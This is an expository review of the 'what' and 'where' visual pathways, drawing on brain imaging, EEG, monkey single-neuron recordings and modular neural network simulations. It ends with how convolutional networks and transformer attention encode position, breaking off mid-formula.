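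Decoding uses such patterns. If a classifier trained on part of the data predicts a picture's side better than chance on the rest, the region carries information about side. A stricter version tests whether the region encodes category separately from side. The researcher trains the classifier to tell faces from cars using pictures on the left, then tests it on pictures on the right. If it still succeeds, the same rule separates faces from cars on both sides.

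### Object information in the dorsal pathway

Konen and Kastner (2008), in *Two hierarchically organized neural systems for object information in human visual cortex*, found object-selective responses in several areas along the dorsal pathway, and a similar progression in the dorsal and ventral pathways. In intermediate areas, the selective responses depended on the object's size and the viewpoint. In higher areas, including the lateral occipital complex in the ventral pathway and two areas in the parietal lobe, the selectivity did not depend on size and viewpoint in the same way.

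Parietal cortex should carry some shape information, since a hand cannot grasp an object properly without it. Baker and Kravitz cite Konen and Kastner's experiment, and a later one by Vaziri-Pashkam and Xu (2019), as evidence of a sensitivity to shape that is distinct from grasping. As Borst and colleagues note, most of Konen and Kastner's pictures were not associated with an action, and all appeared in the same place, so neither a "where" nor a "how" account predicts the parietal response.

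Borst and colleagues think their own account does predict it, because the pictures appeared one after another and the dorsal system processes sequences. This explanation is unconvincing, because most imaging experiments show pictures one after another, and a sequence alone gives no reason for a region to respond selectively to objects.

### Location information in the ventral pathway

Kamitani and colleagues (2017) point out that a population of neurons in the higher areas of the ventral pathway may still preserve an object's position, even though each neuron responds to objects over a wide part of the visual field. Two neurons with wide, overlapping fields can indicate a position between the centers of those fields by how strongly each responds.

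Schwarzlose, Swisher and colleagues (2008), in *The distribution of category and location information across object-selective regions*, carried out the broadest survey. They used fMRI to find eight regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or objects in general. Volunteers then saw faces, bodies, scenes and cars at the point of fixation, above it and below it, which made 12 conditions. Schwarzlose's doctoral thesis gives the analysis in detail (*Principles governing the large-scale organization of object selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, 2008). She split the scans into two halves and correlated the pattern of voxel activity for each condition in one half with the pattern for every condition in the other. Two differences between average correlations, written *r*, then measure the two codes:

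category information across positions = *r*(same category, different position) − *r*(different category, different position)

location information across categories = *r*(same position, different category) − *r*(different position, different category).

The first is positive if, for example, the pattern produced by a face above fixation is more like the pattern produced by a face below fixation than the pattern produced by a car below fixation.

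All eight regions carried category information across positions (p ≤ 0.001 in each), while the early visual cortex, tested for comparison, carried none (p = 0.98). Six of the eight carried location information across categories. The exceptions were the body-selective area on the fusiform gyrus (on the underside of the temporal lobe) and the neighbouring face-selective area, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

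The pictures at fixation were smaller than the others, so some of what looked like location information might have been size information. Schwarzlose repeated the main analysis with only the upper and lower positions, where the sizes matched, and again found location information in every region except the fusiform body area. The regions came in pairs, one on the underside of the temporal lobe and one on the outer side of the brain. In every pair, the outer region carried more location information, though the two did not differ reliably in category information. Location information therefore varies by degree across object-recognition regions, which a sharp boundary between "what" and "where" would not produce.

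Schwarzlose and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against a strict physical separation of category and location information, though the two remain "functionally independent". In the terms used here, most of these regions have separate codes for category and location but not separate parts for them. According to the thesis, this independence holds for the pattern as a whole. Individual voxels or neurons may still mix the two, just as shape and side can be read separately from a pair of units that each combine them.

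Kravitz, Kriegeskorte and Baker (2010), in *High-level visual object representations are constrained by position*, also found that object-selective cortex was highly sensitive to position, but its responses distinguished objects much less well when the objects were in different positions. This conflicts with Schwarzlose's finding less than it seems to. Schwarzlose showed that some category information survives a change of position and found no reliable evidence that any was lost, which doesn't establish that none was. Faces, scenes, bodies and cars are also very different from one another, and a code may keep such broad distinctions across positions while losing finer ones.

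*Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* summarises two experiments that used pictures of real objects to compare human visual areas with 14 convolutional networks. The brain and the networks differed in how strongly they coded identity relative to non-identity features, and in how tolerance to image transformations developed. The part of the object representation that stayed the same across transformations grew from lower to higher visual areas in people, but shrank from lower to higher layers in the networks.

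The networks do recognise objects, but the paper suggests that a network can attach one label to every view of an object without preserving the relations among objects. For instance, a cup might lie closer to a bowl than to a chair in the network's activations when all three are large, but closer to the chair when all three are small. The network could still name each object correctly at both sizes.

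### Which pathway carries category first

Object information in the dorsal pathway may be copied from the ventral pathway. If so, it should appear later in the dorsal pathway than in the ventral. fMRI is too slow to test this, since blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp and can track changes millisecond by millisecond, though it locates their sources only roughly.

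Ayzenberg, Simmons and Behrmann (2023), in *Temporal asymmetries and interactions between dorsal and ventral visual pathways*, reanalysed recordings from 20 adults who wore a net of 256 electrodes. The volunteers had viewed five pictures in each of four categories (tools, other graspable objects, insects and birds) while watching for a picture dimmer than the rest. For each moment in the recordings, a classifier learned the categories from three pictures of each kind and was tested on the other two, so it could not succeed by memorising pictures. Guessing would give 25 per cent correct.

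| | Electrodes over parietal cortex (dorsal) | Electrodes over lateral occipital cortex (ventral) |
|---|---|---|
| First decoding above chance | 66 ms (28.5% correct) | 94 ms (29.1% correct) |
| Best decoding | 210 ms (35.2% correct) | 246 ms (34.9% correct) |

Information that appears in the dorsal electrodes 28 milliseconds before it appears in the ventral ones is hard to explain as a copy from the ventral pathway. Ayzenberg and colleagues also tested whether past activity in one set of electrodes helped predict later activity in the other set, beyond what that set's own past could predict. The dorsal signals predicted the ventral ones better than the reverse. They conclude that the dorsal pathway provides important input to the ventral pathway for recognising objects.

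The evidence that the dorsal signal came first is weaker than the reported p-value, below 0.001, suggests. To test whether the gap was consistent, the researchers drew 10,000 random resamples from the 20 participants and found that the dorsal signal came first in 70.1 per cent of them. They then compared this share with 50 per cent, as if each resample were a new observation. But all the resamples come from the same 20 people, and drawing more would make the p-value arbitrarily small. The 70.1 per cent is the informative figure, and it means that the dorsal signal did not come first in about three resamples out of ten.

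Even if the order is right, the early signal may not reflect recognition. The experimenters had equalised the pictures for brightness and fine detail, but tools and birds still have different outlines, and with only five pictures per category, a crude difference in outline could raise accuracy from 25 to 28.5 per cent. Dorsal signals could also predict ventral signals without driving them, if an earlier area feeds both pathways and reaches the parietal cortex sooner.

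Karimi-Rouzbahani (2018), in *Three-stage processing of category and variation information by entangled interactive mechanisms*, used EEG to look for category along with position, size, viewpoint and lighting. Ten people saw animals, cars, faces and planes for 50 milliseconds each, at three distances from the centre of gaze. He measured how far apart two conditions lay in the recorded signals with the index

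*d*′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √[(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average signals for the two conditions and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. A large *d*′ means that the averages are far apart compared with the scatter around them. Electrodes over occipital, parietal, temporal and prefrontal cortex all carried considerable information about both category and the other properties. With 31 recording electrodes, each of which picks up activity from a wide area, this is better evidence that the information is widespread than that any one lobe holds all of it.

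### Links between the pathways

The two kinds of information could mix through many anatomical routes. Baker and Kravitz describe a large fibre bundle in the human brain, the vertical occipital fasciculus, that connects parietal and occipitotemporal cortex. In monkeys, area TEO in the ventral pathway connects with two dorsal areas, and the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, may relay signals between the pathways. One of the dorsal pathway's three main outputs goes to the medial temporal lobe, which also receives signals from the ventral pathway.

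Area MT, which responds to motion, is especially hard to assign to one pathway. Diagrams often put it in the dorsal pathway, where it has dense connections, but it also connects with ventral area V4 and with regions around the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the temporal lobe. When Young (1992) analysed the known connections statistically, MT grouped with the early visual areas and not with either pathway. Motion is useful to both pathways because it helps an observer follow an object and can also reveal the object's shape or the identity of a person walking by.

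In 2021, Pitcher and Ungerleider proposed that the route from the primary visual cortex through MT and along the superior temporal sulcus is a third pathway, specialised for social perception. Another group used brain activity at rest to infer a different extra route, through lateral occipital areas to MT. Others have instead proposed a lateral pathway for recognising actions, which would amount to a second "what" pathway.

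Baker and Kravitz are cautious about proposals that rest mainly on human imaging. Patterns of activity depend partly on what people are doing in the scanner, even when they are resting, so different experiments may suggest different pathways. Connections are more stable, but most of the detailed evidence comes from tracers injected into monkeys' brains, and the methods for scanning human fibres have serious limitations. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much denser the connections within a group of areas must be for it to count as a pathway.

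They still keep the two-pathway framework, because areas within a pathway are more densely connected to each other than to areas outside it. These areas therefore influence each other more and tend to have related functions. Young's analysis supports this, as it recovered the broad ventral and dorsal groups from the connections alone, without using the areas' locations in the brain. On this view, a pathway is a matter of degree. It can have a characteristic function and still carry information that the original hypothesis assigned to the other pathway.

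### Whether the brain uses the decoded information

A successful decoder shows that information is present in a region, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. The classifier has access to every voxel or electrode at once and can pick up differences that no other brain area uses. Schwarzlose herself asks whether the location information she found contributes to perception and behaviour or is a by-product.

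A failure to decode is also ambiguous, because neurons with different preferences may lie so close together that their differences cancel within a voxel. The fusiform body area might carry location information in a pattern too fine for the scanner to detect.

A match with behaviour is some evidence that the brain uses the information. Kravitz and colleagues found that the loss of object information across positions matched people's performance, as expected if perception relied on those responses. But information can serve one purpose and be unavailable for another. Patient DF's parietal cortex is active when she grasps an object, even though she cannot report the object's shape.

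Interfering with a region provides stronger evidence. Ayzenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic pulses over the dorsal pathway impaired people's perception of overall shape, which suggests that the object information there is used for more than guiding the hand. They also cite an experiment in which switching off the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys reduced activity in ventral regions while the animals viewed objects. This fits the idea that the dorsal pathway supplies information to the ventral one, but it also makes the magnetic experiments harder to interpret. A pulse over parietal cortex may impair shape perception either by destroying shape information held there or by disturbing the temporal areas connected to it.

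## Evidence from single-cell recordings

A voxel in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, so researchers can't tell from it whether single neurons mix identity with location or whether separate neurons for each lie side by side. To find out, they lower a fine electrode into a monkey's cortex and count the electrical impulses, or spikes, that a neuron fires while the monkey looks at pictures. The neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field where a picture can change its firing. Researchers measure distances in the visual field in degrees, and a thumb's width at arm's length covers about two.

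Receptive fields get larger along the ventral pathway. *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information in the Primate Medial Temporal Lobe* gives typical widths of 0.5 to 2 degrees near the centre of gaze in the primary visual cortex, 2 to 10 degrees in the intermediate area V4, and 10 to 30 degrees in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The stimuli that neurons respond to also become more complex, from a short line at one angle to a whole shape such as a face or a hand. In the classical picture, an IT neuron responds to its preferred shape at any size and across much of the visual field. A parietal neuron's firing depends instead on where something is or how it moves.

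### Position in the inferior temporal cortex

Op de Beeck and Vogels (2000), in *Spatial Sensitivity of Macaque Inferior Temporal Neurons*, published the first detailed maps of IT receptive fields in awake monkeys. For each of 72 neurons, they chose the shape that produced the strongest response and flashed it at 56 points, 4 degrees apart, while the monkey held its gaze still. They defined field size as the square root of the area in which the response was at least half its maximum. Sizes averaged 10.3 degrees and ranged from 2.8 to about 26.

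About half the neurons responded at or near their maximum when the shape was at the centre of gaze. The others peaked elsewhere, mostly within a few degrees of the centre. Responses usually fell off smoothly around a single peak, so the firing rate gives some indication of how far the shape is from the peak. Position would be much harder to read from the firing if a neuron's field moved whenever the shape changed. Op de Beeck and Vogels mapped six neurons with a second shape and found that the fields' centres moved by only 0.8 degrees on average in each direction, though six is a small sample.

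DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003), in *Anterior Inferotemporal Neurons of Monkeys Engaged in Object Recognition*, found that neurons were much more sensitive to position than Op de Beeck and Vogels had reported. Two monkeys learned to identify four outline shapes, each about 0.6 degrees wide, by looking towards one of four corners of the screen. The shape appeared at the centre of gaze or 1.5 degrees to the left or right. The monkeys were 94 and 88 per cent correct at the centre and only slightly worse at the sides, but the neurons' responses changed greatly with position. Among the 146 neurons that responded to the shapes, the median drop in response from a neuron's best position to its worst was about 60 per cent. The drop expected from the receptive fields that Op de Beeck and Vogels had measured was 18 per cent.

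Changing a shape's position altered the median neuron's firing by 11.5 spikes per second, and changing the shape itself altered it by 10.4. The neurons were about equally sensitive to both, even though the monkeys had to report only the shape. DiCarlo and Maunsell ruled out eye movements and the fine detail of the outlines as explanations, but not the small size of the shapes or the long training with shapes at the same few positions. Size probably matters, since Op de Beeck and Vogels found that the average receptive field widened from 9 to 12 degrees when they used larger stimuli.

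The rank order of the neurons' responses to the shapes was much more stable across positions than the strength of those responses. Of the 54 neurons that clearly distinguished the shapes at their best position, 25 still did so at their second-best position, and 24 of those 25 had the same best and worst shapes at both. Neurophysiologists often call this stable ordering position tolerance, although response strength may change a great deal.

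### Shape in the parietal cortex

The classical view of the dorsal pathway needed a similar correction. In 1998, Sereno and Maunsell reported in *Shape selectivity in primate lateral intraparietal cortex* that some neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the dorsal pathway, respond more to some shapes than to others. Researchers already knew that parietal regions controlling reaching and grasping contain neurons selective for the shape, size and orientation of objects, as Perry and Fallah (2014) describe in *Feature integration and object representations along the dorsal stream visual hierarchy*. Those neurons fit the view that the dorsal pathway guides action, but the LIP neurons are harder to explain that way because they were selective even when the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still.

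A neuron can distinguish shapes without helping the animal recognise them. Perry and Fallah suggest that dorsal areas use an "intermediate" representation of an object, which may help to select one moving object among several but need not lead to recognition. LIP neurons also distinguish shapes less finely than anterior IT neurons, both individually and as a population, according to a comparison by Lehky and Sereno described in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*.

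### How a population can be tolerant to position and still carry it

Position-tolerant neurons can still carry information about position, as two imaginary neurons, A and B, illustrate. Each neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, is a number for the object multiplied by a number for its position. A's object number is 3 for a face and 1 for a car, and B's is 1 for a face and 3 for a car. For both neurons, the position number is 10 on the left and 30 on the right. This gives the following firing rates.

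| Picture | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face on the left | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Face on the right | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Car on the left | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Car on the right | 30 | 90 | 120 |

Both neurons are tolerant to position, since at either position A responds three times as strongly to a face as to a car and B does the reverse. The picture is therefore a face whenever A fires more than B. Their combined rate also indicates position, since a total of 120 means the picture is on the right, whether it shows a face or a car. Position information would be absent only if the position number were the same on both sides, because moving the picture would then not change either neuron's firing rate.

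This pair of neurons has separate codes for identity and position, but each neuron contributes to both codes, as units U and V did for shape and side in the earlier example. Losing either neuron would therefore impair the readout of both identity and position.

Real IT neurons do seem to multiply. Ratan Murty and Arun (2018), in *Multiplicative mixing of object identity and image attributes in single inferior temporal neurons*, recorded from 127 neurons while monkeys saw objects that varied in position, size, rotation and viewpoint. They compared two formulas for the response to object *o* with attribute *s*, such as a particular position:

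response = *f*(*o*) × *g*(*s*), or response = *f*(*o*) + *g*(*s*).

They estimated *f* and *g* from half the trials and predicted the responses in the other half. The product predicted these responses slightly but reliably better than the sum did, and about as well as the neurons' variability allowed.

This small advantage in single neurons adds up over a population. When Ratan Murty and Arun simulated populations that followed each formula, a decoder identified the object correctly 96 per cent of the time with multiplication and 87 per cent with addition. For the attributes, the figures were 65 and 52 per cent.

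They also looked for neurons sensitive to identity alone. Only 23 of the 127 were, while 83 were sensitive to both identity and the attributes. The 23 were less informative about objects. With ten objects to choose from, decoding from them was 22 per cent correct, compared with 43 per cent for the neurons sensitive to both.

### Reading position from many neurons

*Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* was an early demonstration of tolerant decoding. A classifier could read an object's identity and category from as little as 12.5 milliseconds of activity in about 100 randomly selected IT neurons, and this information generalised over a range of positions and sizes. The same neurons also carried coarse information about position and size.

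Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) asked how such information changes along the ventral pathway. In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, they used 5,760 images of 64 objects, with each object at varying positions, sizes and poses against natural backgrounds. They recorded from V4 and IT cortex and trained linear decoders, which can only add up weighted responses. For horizontal position, for example,

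estimated position = *w*₀ + *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ,

where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the responses of *n* recording sites to an image and the decoder learns the weights *w* in training.

Hong and colleagues found that position, size and pose were all easier to read from IT cortex than from V4, as was identity. Position should have been harder to read from IT if the ventral pathway gradually discarded it to arrive at identity. Responses in IT also predicted better than those in V4 which properties people would find easy or hard to judge.

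A linear decoder measures how accessible information is, so this result doesn't mean that IT cortex contains more information than the areas that supply it. Against a natural background, a neuron with a small receptive field may respond to an edge whether it belongs to the object or to the scenery, so a weighted sum of such responses doesn't reliably indicate the object's position. To locate or identify the object, a system first has to separate it from the background.

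In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) replicated the position result. The original correlations between decoded and true positions in IT cortex were 0.63 horizontally and 0.66 vertically. With more than 150 neural recording units, they obtained about 0.60 and 0.68.

They then asked whether responses in IT cortex reflect an object's position on the retina or its perceived position. They separated the two with an illusion in which a stationary object looks shifted to the left after someone watches stripes drift to the right. The 22 people they tested placed objects 0.20 degrees too far left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees too far right after leftward motion. In monkeys, the researchers trained a decoder on IT responses recorded before the drifting stripes and applied it unchanged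 to responses recorded afterwards. The decoded position moved 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion. It moved 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward motion, but this shift was not statistically significant.

Only half of the predicted pattern was significant. A general leftward bias in the decoder could explain why the two shifts were unequal in size, but not the 0.84-degree difference between the two directions of motion. IT cortex must do more than pass on the object's position on the retina. The shift could still originate in an earlier area that adapts to motion, and the study compared the results with people's judgements rather than the monkeys' own.

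### Different maps of space

Even if both pathways carry identity and location, they may represent them differently. In 2011, Sereno and Lehky compared how neurons in LIP and anterior IT cortex responded to stimuli at eight locations. They used multidimensional scaling, which places two locations close together on a map if they produce similar patterns of firing. Distances on the LIP map matched the physical distances better than distances on the IT map did, according to *Functional MRI Representational Similarity Analysis Reveals a Dissociation between Discriminative and Relative Location Information in the Human Visual System*.

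A decoder can tell locations apart even if their firing patterns do not reflect how the locations are arranged in space. Suppose three locations lie in a row and each produces its own firing pattern, with all three patterns equally different from one another. A decoder can identify the location every time, but the patterns do not show that one location lies between the other two. Such a code may be enough to tell which of two known places an object occupies, but it is a poor basis for reaching towards a new one.

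To reach for an object, the brain also has to account for where the eyes are pointing. If they point 10 degrees left, an object 5 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze is 5 degrees to the left of straight ahead. Sereno, Sereno and Lehky (2014), in *Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons*, had monkeys look at the same target with their eyes at different angles. The angle affected neurons in both areas, but the effects were more common and stronger in LIP. *Spatial Modulation of Primate Inferotemporal Responses by Eye Position* concludes that both pathways combine information about objects and space, but in different ways and for different goals, so a dichotomy between objects and space does not capture how the pathways differ.

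The two areas also respond differently to a change of task. In *Attention Effects on Neural Population Representations for Shape and Location*, Sereno and Lehky (2018) had monkeys match either the shape or the location of a stimulus, using the same kind of trial for both tasks. Attending to shape made IT responses to different shapes more distinct, but attending to location did not make LIP responses to different locations more distinct.

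Single neurons in the prefrontal cortex often hold in memory both what an object is and where it is. In *Integration of What and Where in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Rao, Rainer and Miller (1997) had monkeys remember first an object and then its location. Of the 123 neurons active during the delays, 64 were sensitive to both. This result is compatible with two separate pathways that converge on the prefrontal cortex, so it is weaker evidence about the pathways themselves than the IT and LIP recordings are.

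### Separate codes or separate parts

The recordings suggest that identity and position have separate codes in the same tissue. A decoder can read an object's identity from IT neurons even when its position changes, and Yakubovskaya and colleagues decoded position for eight different objects with one set of weights. Most of the neurons Ratan Murty and Arun recorded would contribute to decoding both identity and position.

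Someone who believes in separate parts can reply that a region may carry information it has no role in processing. Op de Beeck and Vogels allow that position sensitivity in IT cortex may be left over from earlier areas. The peaks they found cluster around the centre of gaze, whereas those of parietal neurons are spread more evenly over the visual field. Position information in IT cortex might also serve only to track how an object's parts fit together, which would make it a component of recognition. LIP represents space more accurately than IT cortex does, and shape more coarsely. Even IT cortex may be partly divided by function, since *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks reveals functional hubs for visual processing* reports that the voxels there that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects. Together with the opposite effects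 of temporal and parietal lesions, this evidence makes it plausible that there are two specialised systems with some information passing between them.

But leakage is a poor explanation of Hong and colleagues' result. If position information were left over from earlier areas, it should become harder to decode along the ventral pathway, but it becomes easier. Attention also affects identity and position information in the same way. In *Object decoding with attention in inferior temporal cortex*, monkeys saw three objects at once while activity was recorded from about 200 IT neurons. Decoders recovered much less about each object's identity and position than when it appeared alone. When a monkey attended to one object, the pattern of activity moved back towards the pattern for that object on its own.

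The recordings don't show whether the monkey uses the position information in IT cortex when it judges where something is. An experimenter could test this by silencing IT neurons while a monkey reports an object's position. If the reports stayed accurate, the parietal cortex could still be responsible for location, even though IT cortex also carries position information.

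## Whether artificial networks keep identity and position apart

Researchers can choose how to wire an artificial network, train it, and then check where information about identity and position has ended up. This lets them test whether one pathway would work as well as two, which nobody can do by rewiring a monkey's visual system. The results matter for interpretability because a method that looks for a "what" part or a "where" part can find one only if the network has one.

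### Splitting a network by hand

Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, built small networks that had to classify a shape and report its position at the same time. The input was a 5-by-5 grid. Each of nine shapes filled five cells of a 3-by-3 block, which could appear in nine positions, making 81 images. Nine output units stood for the shapes and nine for the positions. In some networks, every hidden unit connected to all 18 outputs. In others, some hidden units connected only to the shape outputs and the rest only to the position outputs.

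The split networks did better only when their hidden units were divided in the right proportion. In *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000) report that the best split network had 14 hidden units for shape, the harder task, and 4 for position. Its final error was practically zero. In *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990) also report that a split network learned much more efficiently if the proportion was right.

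Di Ferdinando and colleagues attribute the advantage to interference. Training adjusts each connection weight *w* in small steps to reduce the error. If the weight affects both tasks, each step combines two corrections:

change in *w* = −*η* × (∂*E*_what/∂*w* + ∂*E*_where/∂*w*),

where *E*_what and *E*_where are the errors on the two tasks and *η* sets the size of the step. Suppose the shape task requires *w* to rise by 0.3 and the position task requires it to fall by 0.2. The weight rises by 0.1, which is too little for shape and the wrong direction for position. In a split network, every weight serves only one task, so this conflict can't arise.

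Deleting one of the 14 shape units would impair shape classification without affecting position. The network therefore has separate parts for shape and position, but only because its designers built it that way.

### Whether training produces the split

Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, set the same task for a group of networks that could divide the work among themselves, extending a design that they had published with Andrew Barto in 1991. It had three "expert" networks and a gating network, which combined the experts' outputs *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃:

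*y* = *g*₁*y*₁ + *g*₂*y*₂ + *g*₃*y*₃.

The gating weights *g* are never negative and add up to 1. In training, the expert that comes closest to the right answer usually receives most of the correction, so it improves on that kind of example and is likely to come closest again. The three experts had 36, 18 and 0 hidden units. In every simulation, one of the larger experts took over the shape task and the expert without hidden units took over the position task. The position task needs no hidden layer because a weighted sum of the cells is enough to tell the positions apart in these images.

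The networks had considerable help in finding this division. They did one task at a time, and the gating network received a signal indicating which one. In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria remarks that such a system is difficult to set up without an inherent bias towards modules.

Di Ferdinando and colleagues used simulated evolution instead. Each of 100 networks inherited a wiring plan that assigned every hidden unit to shape, to position or to both. The networks learned their weights by ordinary training, and those with the smallest errors reproduced, with random mutations. By the end, the average network had 12.2 hidden units for shape, 4.7 for position and 1.1 for both, which is close to the best division found by hand. When the weights had to evolve along with the wiring, the networks never solved the task. Early generations usually had most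 of their hidden units assigned to position, the easier task, and later generations didn't manage to reassign them.

Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, found that whether split networks evolved depended on the error measure used in training. They evolved with the sum of squared errors, which the earlier studies had used. With cross-entropy, now the usual choice for training classifiers, the networks that evolved had no split and learned better than the split ones.

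The reason lies in the correction signal at each output unit. For an output *y* between 0 and 1 and a target *t*, the signal is, apart from a constant factor,

squared error: (*y* − *t*) × *y* × (1 − *y*)

cross-entropy: *y* − *t*.

Suppose the target is 0 and interference from the other task has pushed the output to 0.99. The signal is about 0.0098 with squared error and 0.99 with cross-entropy, about a hundred times as large. A network trained with squared error can barely recover from such a mistake, so it benefits from keeping the tasks apart. A network trained with cross-entropy recovers quickly, and Bullinaria argues that it gains more from the flexibility of shared units than from protection against interference.

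In his later simulations, Bullinaria let the error measure evolve too. It became almost pure cross-entropy, and the networks remained undivided whether they had 9 hidden units or 1,000. Separate modules returned when he limited the number of connections. Once the networks could have only half of the possible connections, hardly any hidden units served both tasks.

Connections take up space in a brain, which may be a reason for brains to have separate pathways. That reason applies less to a standard image classifier, in which each channel usually receives signals from every channel in the previous layer. The tasks also matter, since Bullinaria found another pair of classification problems for which split networks evolved even with full connectivity. These results give researchers no strong reason to expect an ordinary classifier to have one set of units for identity and another for position.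 But the evidence comes from tiny networks that learned 81 images or simple two-number inputs, and later researchers have used much larger networks and more realistic pictures.

### What a pathway retains

Later two-pathway networks support part of the original argument. *A spatial map*, an article on how networks match objects to their locations, cites work by Han and Sereno in which networks with separate identity and location pathways identified and located objects more accurately and efficiently than single-pathway networks. *Modeling the Cortical Visual Pathways Using Artificial Neural Networks* uses simulations by the same two researchers to examine whether both kinds of information have a function in both of the brain's pathways. Each simulated pathway actively retained information about identity and space, even though the two had different jobs.

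It makes sense for a shape pathway to retain some information about position. In the 5-by-5 grid, the same filled cell can be at the top of a shape in one image and at the bottom in another, so the network needs the shape's position to interpret the cell. Decoding position from the shape pathway therefore wouldn't show that the network lacked a division of labour, which its designers had in fact built in.

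Pathways can differ in their input as well as their tasks. Choi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation of Dorsal and Ventral*, gave a "where" branch and a "what" branch different samples of the same picture, to imitate two types of retinal cell. Pathways can also specialise without labels, since networks with parallel pathways that learn only by prediction can develop some of the differences between the two pathways in mammals.

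Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, kept the architecture and the pictures the same and changed only the task. They used a 3D graphics engine to generate up to 100 million pictures, each showing one object against a random background. The objects came from 117 categories, and the engine recorded each object's position, distance and rotation. The researchers then trained copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to estimate different combinations of these properties.

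They also measured how well each network's activations predicted recorded responses in four areas of the ventral pathway, from primary visual cortex to IT cortex. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| What the network learned to report | Match with the ventral pathway |
|---|---|
| Distance only (1 output unit) | 0.399 |
| Object category (117 output units) | 0.412 |
| All spatial properties, category and individual object | 0.411 |
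| Object category, trained on natural photographs | 0.430 |

A network trained only to estimate an object's distance matched the ventral pathway almost as well as one trained to identify the object. The networks' activations were also very similar to each other in the early and middle layers, whatever the task, and diverged mainly in the last few.

Xie and colleagues traced part of this similarity to variety in the training pictures. They trained networks to report an object's distance, position or rotation, using either the full range of object categories or a reduced one. With the full range, category was easier to decode from the intermediate layers, even though these networks were not trained to report it. In networks trained to report category, varying the objects' positions made position easier to decode from the intermediate layers but harder to decode from the last two. A researcher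 testing whether such a classifier keeps identity and position apart would therefore get different answers from different layers.

The comparison with the brain is less certain than the comparison between networks. An average over four areas can hide a difference in IT cortex, where the two-streams hypothesis places object identity. The networks trained on spatial properties did significantly worse in two of five further tests with IT recordings, and better in one, than those trained on category. Xie and colleagues also accept that their measures may miss subtle differences between the networks. Even so, the results count against the inference that a network that resembles the ventral pathway must have learned to recognise objects.

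### Position from the edges of an image

A convolutional network seems to have a simple way of keeping identity and position apart. Each channel applies the same feature detector at every position, so the strength of an activation should depend only on what is in the corresponding patch of the image, while its place on the channel's map gives the position. If an object moves, the pattern of activations should move with it and otherwise stay the same.

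The edges of the image disrupt this arrangement. A detector centred on an edge pixel needs values from beyond the image, and networks usually supply zeros, which is called zero padding. For example, a detector might add up each pixel and its two neighbours in a row of five pixels that all have the value 1. Applying this detector repeatedly, with a zero added at each end every time, gives the following values.

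| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The image has no features, yet after two layers the activations show how far each pixel is from the nearest edge. The effect of the edge spreads one pixel further inwards with each layer. Without padding, the first layer would produce three values, all equal to 3, so positions could not be told apart.

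Real networks pick up position in this way. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) used a small additional network to read position from the activations of VGG-16. The small network had no padding and could recover little about position without those activations. It did much worse when the researchers removed the padding from VGG-16. Adding one ring of zero padding to the small network improved its performance, and a second ring made the effect clearer.

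Islam, Kowal and Jia (2021) followed this with a much larger study of padding and image borders, *Position, Padding and Predictions*. They confirmed that zero padding causes networks to encode absolute position and that networks without padding do not. Encoding position improved performance on some tasks and harmed it on others.

A channel therefore does not necessarily respond to a feature the same way everywhere in the image. The same patch of fur may activate it more strongly in the middle than near an edge, which is one reason the direction that represents a concept may depend on position.

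### Content and position in attention

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, treat their input as a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of text or patches of an image, so "where" means a position in the sequence. In an attention step, the network computes a list of numbers called a query for the token at position *t* and another called a key for the token at position *s*. It then takes the dot product of the two lists, multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The higher this score, the more the token at *s* influences the one at *t*.

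If queries and keys reflect only content, the scores contain no information about word order. The original transformer of 2017 solved this by adding a position vector *p* to each token's content vector *c*. Leaving out the learned weights, the score becomes

(*c*ₜ + *p*ₜ) · (*c*ₛ + *p*ₛ) = *c*ₜ·*c*ₛ + *c*ₜ·*p*ₛ + *p*ₜ·*c*ₛ + *p*ₜ·*p*ₛ.

The first term on the right compares content with content, and the last compares position with position. The two middle terms compare content with position.

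Many newer language models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. RoPE takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Let the query's arrow have length *μ*_q and angle *φ*_q, and the key's arrow length *μ*_k and angle *φ*_k. RoPE turns the query's arrow by *tθ* and the key's by *sθ*, where *θ* is a fixed angle per position. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

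*μ*_q *μ*_k cos((*s* − *t*)*θ* + *φ*_k − *φ*_q).

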